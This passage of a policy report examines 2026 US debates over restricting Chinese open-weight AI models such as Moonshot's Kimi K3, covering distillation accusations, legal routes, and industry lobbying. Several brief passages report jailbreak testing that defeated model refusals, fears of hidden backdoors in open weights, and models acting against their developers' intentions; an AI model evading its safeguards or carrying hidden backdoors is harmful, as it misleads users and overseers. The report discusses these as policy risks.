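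The export ban would have been even harder to defend, because Americans who publish weights have First Amendment rights. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites the protection of code as speech as one reason nobody has closed the exemption for published models. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, when officials considered new limits on Chinese models in 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings warned that an outright ban could face the same constitutional obstacle and suggested procurement rules instead.

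## The 2026 proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Congress did not act on Hawley's bill, but the President and his departments already have wide powers over foreign technology. In July 2026 a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, revived an argument inside the Trump administration about whether to use those powers. By early December no ban on Chinese open models had followed, and nobody had reported any blacklisting for copying American models.

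### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, reports that K3 came second in one independent ranking of all models, third in another, and first in a comparison of web-page coding. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

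K3 was also cheaper than Anthropic's Fable 5, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $50, according to Gordon (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. A company that generates 100 million tokens a day would save $3,500 a day, or nearly $1.3 million a year, by switching to K3.

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures in 2025:

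- The Commerce Department thought of putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a blacklist for exports.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office discussed an advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host these models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
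- Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. Some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left the government, and officials more worried about security had gained influence. One of Axios's sources still expected a slower approach than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

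According to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*, a White House official called the reports "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban. The denial is partly consistent with the reports, because none of the four measures was a blanket ban on downloading.

On 22 July, in response to the reports, the Little Tech Association, a new group whose signatories included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official. The Next Web counted nearly 200 start-ups behind the letters, while *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the number of companies as 179. The signatories asked for targeted safeguards and argued that a ban would hand the market to a few large companies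 without stopping the models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, who founded one of the start-ups, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would die instantly. He had a stake in the outcome and gave no count, but a young company that has built its product on a free model would be in trouble if it had to pay Anthropic's prices. On 24 July, larger companies published their own letter defending open models.

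By the end of that week, officials were talking far more about particular companies than about Chinese models as a class. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration had praised open models while accusing Moonshot of theft, which would allow it to punish one developer without restricting the others. But an official described the talks about blacklisting Moonshot as preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

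In August the White House finished a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that limits on Chinese models were "an access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating separately.

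### The evidence of distillation

Kratsios made the accusation on X on 22 July. Chiacu of Reuters quoted his post the same day: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." CyberScoop reported that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He further alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules keep from Chinese companies, and had used them in Thailand.

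Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's answers, and a second model trained on those answers can pick it up. Such watermarks would be good evidence if outsiders could check them, but neither Bessent, speaking on television, nor Kratsios, posting on social media, published supporting data with his claim.

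Moonshot did not answer reporters at first and later denied the charge, according to MacCarthy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It also claimed, without offering evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

Anthropic gave the most specific public figures. According to the German broadcaster DW, it said in February that it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, through hundreds of fake accounts. If Anthropic was right, people connected with Moonshot were collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. But Fable 5 did not come out until June, so these exchanges cannot show that Moonshot copied it.

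The dates make the strongest form of this specific charge harder to sustain. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June under the Commerce Department's order, and restored it about three weeks later. The public could use it for only about two and a half weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Training a model of K3's size normally takes months, so Fable cannot have shaped most of the training. But a few weeks of Fable's answers could have helped with fine-tuning, which comes last and needs far less data.

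Dean Ball, by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of Moonshot's K3. According to Uren, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it matters less as training methods change. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

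The allegation about chips has better support. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including some from the Blackwell generation, to which the GB300 belongs. The Commerce Department opened a formal inquiry into Chinese companies' access to such chips.

On 8 September three American security agencies extended the accusation of copying to six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their advisory, which imposes no penalty, described the copying as "industrial-scale", The Next Web reported. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a draft House bill in April from Representative Bill Huizenga. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them. Huizenga later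 offered the proposal as an amendment to a larger bill, under the name Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

Proof of distillation would be a reason to punish Moonshot, but it would not show that K3 is dangerous to use. An equally capable model that Moonshot had built entirely by itself would pose the same risks.

### What each legal route could do

Officials had several powers that differed greatly in what they could restrict, though press reports often treated them all as ways to ban a model.

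| Route | Whom it binds | Could it stop a download? | Copies already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American firms that supply the listed company | No | Unaffected |
| Sanctions | Americans who deal with the sanctioned company | Perhaps from the company's own page, less clearly from someone else's copy | Probably legal to keep |
| Supply-chain rules on information technology | Anyone who imports, installs or uses the banned technology | Yes, on paper | The rule could forbid further use or spare existing users |
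| Procurement bans | Agencies and their contractors | No | Agencies remove them, and contractors keep them out of government work |
| Conditions on hosts | Companies that run the model for others | Only if "host" includes sites that store files | Unaffected on a user's own machines |

An Entity List designation seems unlikely to cut off American access to a company's models, although Axios wrote that it effectively would. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) says the list restricts what American firms may supply to the listed company, and a person who downloads a free file supplies nothing. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, when it was still called Zhipu, yet Hugging Face could run the company's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its own network in July 2026. A designation would still hurt Moonshot, which needs American technology to grow. The Information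 reports that Moonshot was already planning a much larger K4 and would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it. This fits Khawam's argument on Lawfare that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, since Moonshot depends on American hardware until it releases a model and needs nothing American after that.

Sanctions would go further, because a 1977 emergency-powers law lets the government freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account, and American businesses could no longer pay for Moonshot's own service. But the law does not let the President block imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they halted the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok, but no court has decided whether the exemption covers model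 weights.

The closest precedent for published software is Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, and GitHub took down its code. The Treasury then said Americans could still copy and study that code. In 2024 an appeals court held that the service's self-running programs, which nobody could alter or switch off, were not property that the Treasury could block. Moonshot similarly has no control over a copy of K3 on an American company's server, though a court might treat its licence as a continuing interest in that copy.

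Only Commerce's supply-chain power could clearly cover a download. A 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit the purchase, import, installation or use of information technology from a foreign adversary if it finds an undue risk to national security. In June 2024 Commerce used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from a later date, updating it there, but did not penalise people who kept the program. A rule on K3 could do the same or forbid use altogether. Because the order rests on the same emergency law, wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, which is also the maximum in Hawley's bill. Opponents could therefore invoke that law's exemption for informational materials as well as the First Amendment.

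Procurement bans are the least vulnerable to legal challenge, but also the narrowest in scope. The existing defence ban on DeepSeek lets contractors use it in work for other customers, although a company with both defence and other work may prefer to remove it everywhere.

Pressure on hosts would matter more for K3 than for most open models, because K3 is so large. Even if a user compresses each weight to half a byte, the file takes up:

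2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them just to hold the model. Few small companies own that much hardware, and most rent access from a host. The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have required hosts to guarantee that a Chinese model was secure. Nobody can prove that a model with trillions of weights contains no hidden flaw, so a strict version of that requirement would have effectively banned commercial hosting of Chinese models. It would have had little effect on small models that run on a laptop.

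American officials acknowledge that they cannot realistically remove or block models that companies have already downloaded, according to the trade magazine Open Source For You. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, adds that modified versions and foreign subsidiaries would make a ban even harder to enforce. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative that a company hosted in Europe. The American coding company Cursor, for example, has already built an agent on Kimi. Under the European test of one third of the original training compute, almost any fine-tuned version of K3 would still count as Moonshot's model, and a similar American rule would also cover Cursor's product.

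### The June order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The order kept an American product from foreigners, whereas a ban on K3 would keep a foreign product from Americans.

The order took effect at once because Anthropic held the only copies and had to obey. Americans also lost access, although the order's text did not cover them. Anthropic called the order disproportionate, arguing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability in question and that the precedent could stop every laboratory from releasing new models. Three days later, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the order, saying it had taken the best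 tools away from defenders.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and gained from the gap, with its shares rising by 33%. In August, a group of U.S. senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was giving buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open models. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) places the order in a history of controls that have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

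The government could not withdraw K3 with such a letter, so if it uses its strongest powers only where they work, it will use them against American closed models. Buyers who want a model that no official can switch off will then have a reason to choose an open one, and the best open models are Chinese.

### The arguments over security and cost

Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned in a letter to Lutnick on 29 July that Chinese developers might hide backdoors in open weights and that audits give only limited assurance. He cited research by the contractor Booz Allen that found Chinese models write worse, more vulnerable code for American users. Defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the military, so a flaw in Kimi could end up in a weapon system.

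The fear of a backdoor is reasonable, though Cotton's letter cites no actual case. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called such claims a misconception, but his company sold the chips that open models run on. The evidence of weak safeguards is firmer. In one test of prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests and American models answered 8%, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). That result applies only to the versions tested. K3 also completed a simulated network attack in the joint American and British tests, though far less reliably than the best American closed models.

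A ban would address these dangers unevenly. It could keep a backdoor out of hospitals and power companies, because they obey the law. It would hardly affect criminals who want help with an attack, since they are already willing to break the law and can download K3 from a server abroad.

Cotton also worried about dependence on Chinese models. He cited an estimate, from a report by a commission that advises Congress on China, that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on them. Open Source For You puts the Chinese share of the tokens that businesses buy through OpenRouter at 45 to 46%. Neither figure measures the economy as a whole. The first does not show how much each start-up relies on a Chinese model, and OpenRouter attracts the customers who shop around for cheap models. Still, both suggest that a ban would hurt thousands of American businesses.

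Those businesses would have weaker American alternatives. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on a general index, compared with 53.9 for K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware. By December the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Moonshot's latest. A company could accept that delay for many tasks. Cotton wanted to shorten it, and combined his proposed restrictions with a call to support American open models.

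Uren opposed an outright ban because Chinese models are cheaper, companies can run them on their own hardware, and Hugging Face had just shown that they help in defence. But he did not think open release was safe. He expected that open models with their safeguards removed would soon be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. He also noted reports that Beijing was considering export limits on its own open models, partly because the Chinese government would not want such tools in everyone's hands either. Those limits would be far more effective than anything Washington could do, because China can stop Moonshot before it publishes a model.

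MacCarthy proposed requiring the same safety tests for all models, Chinese or not. This has the advantage of addressing the danger instead of the country, but an open model that failed would already be in circulation unless its developer had submitted it for testing before release. Another Just Security article, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also proposes starting with tests, but then restricting Chinese models.

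### What the government had done by December

As of mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese company over distillation, according to the newsletter writer Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Zhou instead described procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by the laboratories. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

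The strongest official measure targeted chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify who is using their machines, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. The rule does not stop Americans from using K3, but if Kratsios was right about the servers in Thailand, it would make it harder for Moonshot to train K4 in the same way.

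Trade politics seem to explain part of this restraint. Trump left for Asia on the day of the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, and said the two countries had "a very good relationship". Two days later Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) cites Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger Beijing or American industry. It was not clear whether the idea had much support.

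On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that called for further restrictions. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as users of Chinese models, and warned that American companies might need years to remove the models later. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building stronger American open models. The infrastructure restriction would extend to private companies that have no government contract, such as electricity suppliers. Under these recommendations, an ordinary business or a student could still download K3.

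On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies in every sector benefit from open models and their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

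## The 2026 dispute over who was lobbying for restrictions

On 25 July 2026, nine days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied Washington to restrict open models. Both companies sell closed models and were preparing to go public, a bad time to face cheap substitutes. Critics saw the report as confirmation of the regulatory capture they had alleged since 2023. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban, and OpenAI signed a letter against one. The companies that organised the defence of open models also had a lot of money at stake.

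### What the reporters' sources said

The central claim is a single sentence quoted by Vogel (2026) in *What's with Silicon Valley's split over closing boarders to Chinese AI?* In it, five people close to the discussions say that the two companies "have lobbied regulators in Washington to restrict open-source A.I. models". The five are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any worked for rivals such as Nvidia or Microsoft. The sentence also does not specify which officials the companies approached, or whether they wanted a ban, sanctions on particular developers or compulsory safety tests.

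The newspaper returned to the subject in a later article, sourced to more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the article said that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Five of the sources also said the administration had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers, but this does not show that either company had proposed those measures.

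The Information's own sources said that both companies were raising alarms about Chinese open models and trying to widen the government's planned review of new models to include competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of those competitors wanted officials to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable.

Two news organisations reported much the same thing, so the companies probably did lobby about Chinese open models. It is much less clear what they asked for. A request that Meta undergo the same review as OpenAI might slow Meta down, but it is much milder than a request to outlaw Kimi K3.

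The companies' lobbying disclosures do not settle the question. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. A conversation about Moonshot could fall under several of these headings. For example, a complaint about Moonshot's Nvidia chips would count as lobbying on export controls.

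Both companies, along with Google, reviewed a draft of the White House's testing framework in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). If they tried to bring open models under the review, they seem to have failed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote that the finished programme apparently left out open models, including American ones.

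### The companies' public record

OpenAI's record is mixed. In March 2025, in its published proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it suggested that the countries with the freest access to American chips ban Chinese-made equipment and models that violate privacy or create security risks. It later said it was not asking for limits on people who use models such as DeepSeek's. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss for anyone to download.

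In July 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Axios that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. His denial did not cover others at OpenAI or restrictions short of a ban. Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that when journalists asked Brockman about a ban, he said "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly say he opposed one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". In the company's view, that progress showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that OpenAI has not explained how open models would fit into that framework.

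Anthropic has been more openly sceptical of open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long argued that powerful open models are harder to keep safe because nobody can withdraw or update them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that releasing K3's weights would spread "broadly uncontrollable powerful AI". He expected this to bring both a boom in entrepreneurship and unforeseeable dangers. In June, Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. This power could stop an open release, but it would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

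### The letter of 24 July

The day before the *Times* article appeared, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, which Nvidia hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter was separate from those that start-ups had sent to the administration two days earlier. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted open models in his first post on X, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft followed nine minutes later.

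OpenAI and Google were not among the first 25 signatories, but both joined that weekend. Willison counted 235 by 2 August. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the later version published by Microsoft, lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

Most of the letter is about economics. It argues that open models let companies and universities use advanced AI without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It also argues that open models create competition among developers, cloud services, chips and applications, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories asked the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

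The letter concedes one of the main arguments for restriction, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, as Hugging Face's experience that month had illustrated. They add that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

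The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique in the tradition of open-source software, which surprised Willison. But it accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a real problem and recommends targeted legal and commercial measures against them. It does not explain how to tell which efforts are unlawful. Anthropic complained about fake accounts, which breach a provider's terms, but a breach of contract is not necessarily theft. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, thought Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the derision they got for claiming rights over their models' outputs after training on other people's work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, though it doesn't settle whether Moonshot should be free to use hundreds of fake accounts.

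The letter never mentions China. A company that supported American open models could sign it and still want the government to blacklist Moonshot for copying. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence of what it had asked for in private.

### Amodei's reply

Under pressure to explain why Anthropic had not signed, Amodei published a statement on the company's website on 27 July. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said such protection had never been his goal. He added that the restriction would not stop attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

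His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Whether the model is open makes no difference to that danger, and he thought the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. He worried next about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, and about models with serious alignment problems, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. He thought open models might well be riskier here. He asked for three measures:

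- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation. Amodei thought this could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

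Amodei's denial does not contradict the *Times*, because he denied seeking a ban on open models as a category, whereas the five sources said the companies had sought restrictions. He also called for "policy interventions" against distillation without saying which ones. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions and the Entity List were options for companies that engaged in distillation. Amodei's statement would be true even if Anthropic had supported blacklisting Moonshot, but no public evidence shows that it did. MacCarthy concluded in Just Security that Anthropic seemed to want to target Chinese models while sparing open models in general.

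Amodei and the signatories both opposed a ban, accepted that nobody can recall published weights, and said that open models expand access and give customers more control. They disagreed on two factual questions. The letter says that openness helps outsiders find flaws and develop safeguards, and that wide access helps defenders. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases.

Part of this disagreement comes from their choice of examples. The letter's argument about attackers and defenders concerns hacking, where a defender can use a model to find and fix a flaw quickly. Amodei's example is biology, where he feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter does not discuss biology, so each side could be right about its own example. A single rule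 is hard to write because the same model may be useful in both fields. However, filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might remove the dangerous biological knowledge and leave a model that still helps programmers defend their networks. Amodei also thought that new training methods might make open models safer, and wanted this settled by testing.

### A ban, a distillation crackdown and mandatory testing

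Much of the dispute arose because critics used "ban" to mean any measure that might take an open model off the market, while the companies denied wanting a ban in the narrow sense. The table compares the public positions.

| Measure | What it could do to an open model | Anthropic | OpenAI | July letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | Make a Chinese model illegal to use, however safe it is | Opposed | Signed the letter | Opposes prohibiting open weights, without mentioning China |
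| Crackdown on distillation | Nothing if the developer did not copy, though it may struggle to prove that | In favour | Has warned against distillation | Accepts targeted measures against unlawful extraction |
| Mandatory testing | Block a model that is safe only while its safeguards stay in place | In favour | Wants a national framework, without details | Favours evaluation, but does not address compulsory tests |

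A crackdown on distillation can be narrow. Anthropic can close fake accounts, and the government could fine the people behind them, without affecting anyone who uses K3. Kyle Chan of Brookings says American AI companies want Washington to regulate distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, distinguished legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and cheaper models, from large covert operations to copy American technology.

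Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could still restrict models whose developers had copied nothing. The risk would be greatest if the law also punished companies for hosting a copied model, because an accusation would then have much the same effect as a ban. A cloud provider cannot tell from a model's weights where its training data came from, so its lawyers would probably advise it to drop any model that officials said was copied, even if, as with K3, the officials had published no supporting data.

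Mandatory testing would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. If Moonshot refused to submit its next model, the United States could forbid Americans to use it, but Amodei argued that such bans protect American companies without stopping criminals. If the United States did not enforce the rule, American developers such as Nvidia would have to pass a test for their open models that Moonshot could avoid. Amodei recognised that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought this might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI, but no such agreement exists.

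### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accuser was David Sacks, an AI investor who had been President Trump's AI czar. In July, Nusca (2026), in *What will the White House do about China's new AI models?*, called him the outgoing czar, while Weber and Renbarger called him a former one. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) explains that he had given up the title but kept his influence, and that he co-chaired the President's council of science and technology advisers.

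Sacks told Axios that America would lose its lead by adopting "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He did not name a company in that statement, but Axios thought one of his posts could be read as a reply to Anthropic's June proposal. He had made a similar accusation before K3 existed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

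Several founders made similar charges. Barry McCardel, chief executive of the software company Hex, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in bad faith. Suhail Doshi, who had signed the start-ups' letter, said regulation would be "great for Anthropic" because everyone would have to buy from it, according to The Week's *China's 'open-weight' models might be the future*. The founders identified a real motive for the companies to seek restrictions, but gave no evidence of what the companies had asked for. As customers, the founders also had an obvious reason to want cheaper models.

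### Dean Ball's post about regulatory risk

The one text critics could quote was a set of six observations about K3 that Dean Ball posted on X in July, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *On Kimi K3*. Ball had worked on AI policy at the White House before he joined OpenAI, a move Axios reported in June in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

In the fifth observation, Ball guessed that the administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. It would not need to ban them, because agencies could issue warnings without legal force. He gave the hypothetical example of a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. The warnings would not have to be "that well justified", because regulated companies would avoid the risk anyway. He thought the government should probably avoid frightening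 the largest cloud companies into dropping the models, since start-ups would then turn to less trustworthy hosts.

Sacks called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" completely unacceptable. Ball replied that under President Trump, several federal departments had already barred employees from using Chinese AI, based on claims of danger he called ill-justified, and that the bans had sent regulated companies a message. In a longer reply, he said he was trying to describe reality as he saw it, even when it was inconvenient for his own preferences. He had also written in the original post that he might be comfortable with open models that posed K3's level of risk.

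The wording mostly supports him. He introduced the passage as a guess and ended it by assuming that the administration would do something like it. But by saying that officials would "realise" that the strategy was best, he agreed that it suited their aims, and he went on to explain how far they should take it. A start-up founder who read this from an OpenAI executive had some reason to be alarmed. Still, a company lobbying in private would be unlikely to publish its plan on X.

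The idea was also not new. Within days of Ball's post, Axios revealed that officials had considered the discouraging advisory in 2025, before Ball worked for OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore thought Ball had just predicted well, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not driving this". He wrote this before the *Times* published its five sources' account. The earlier plans show that some officials wanted restrictions before K3 appeared, but they don't rule out a role for the companies, since OpenAI had publicly suggested limits on some Chinese models in March 2025.

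The predicted strategy has little merit. Truth on the Market called it protectionism without the usual burden of proof. In an ordinary trade case, the government must show that a foreign product is underpriced and has injured American firms, but a vague warning about backdoors would require no such evidence.

Another of Ball's remarks attracted more anger than it deserved. He wrote that a world dominated by open models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state paying for AI as public infrastructure, and called that future a "dystopian hellscape". Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) presented the phrase as a warning about the dominance of Chinese open technology. Ball did say that China was proposing such a system, but he objected to a state-funded industry in any country.

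### Lambert's explanation from incentives

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, responded to Ball more sympathetically in *Kimi K3*, on his site Interconnects. He agreed that open models slow progress at the frontier by reducing closed laboratories' profit margins. The laboratories then have less money for their next models, and investors expect the companies to be worth less. Lambert considers this good for society, since it spreads power more widely and leaves more time to solve problems. The effect on profit margins also explains why OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from restrictions on open models.

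Lambert wrote that the makers of open models have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do, while competitors have an incentive to exaggerate the risks. He also thought that many prominent commentators had reason to play down the abilities of the best open models. He mentioned Ball's employer in this context, but said Ball personally supported open models. Lambert's explanation doesn't require anyone to lie. A closed laboratory may hire people who already worry about open release, give them evidence of danger and send them to Washington, where they say what they believe. Officials then hear more about the risks than the benefits, and the resulting rule may favour the laboratory even though nobody set out to capture the regulator.

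This is more plausible than a deliberate plot but harder to test, because a company would give the same testimony whether its concern was sincere or merely convenient. One clue is whether it supports rules that would also burden itself. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing meets that standard because it would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, but its support for chip controls does not, because Nvidia would be the one losing sales.

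Lambert thought that openly releasing even Claude Mythos would cause relatively minor damage in mid-2026, but he expected much more dangerous models later and wanted the strongest ones to stay closed for several months before open equivalents appeared. He also had a position in the dispute. He used to build open models at Ai2, and Interconnects AI, which shares its name with his publication, is among the later signatories of the July letter.

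### What the letter's signatories stood to gain

Forlini doubted the high-minded language on all sides and wrote that everyone arguing against a ban had a business interest in preventing one. Nvidia's interest is the plainest. Open models need chips wherever they run, so more models mean more customers. The closed laboratories are large Nvidia customers, but they are developing their own chips, which makes a broad market of smaller buyers more valuable to the company. Huang told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". Nvidia had fought limits on its own sales to China, and Amodei's first measure would have tightened them. The letter Nvidia promoted does not cover chip controls.

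Microsoft rents out the computers on which companies run open models, but it also holds a large stake in OpenAI, so it can profit either way. Meta has much the same reason to promote open models as Stigler's butter producers had to promote bread. It earns its money from advertising and does not depend on selling access to a model, so cheap AI lowers its costs and weakens companies that compete with it for users.

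The smaller signatories mostly buy or host models that others have trained. Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding service, told Forlini that Chinese models could apply "some price pressure" and that the whole industry would welcome it. Baseten and Fireworks, which also signed, were already profiting from hosting cheap Chinese models, according to Weber and Renbarger. The House chairmen later criticised DoorDash, another signatory, for using Chinese models.

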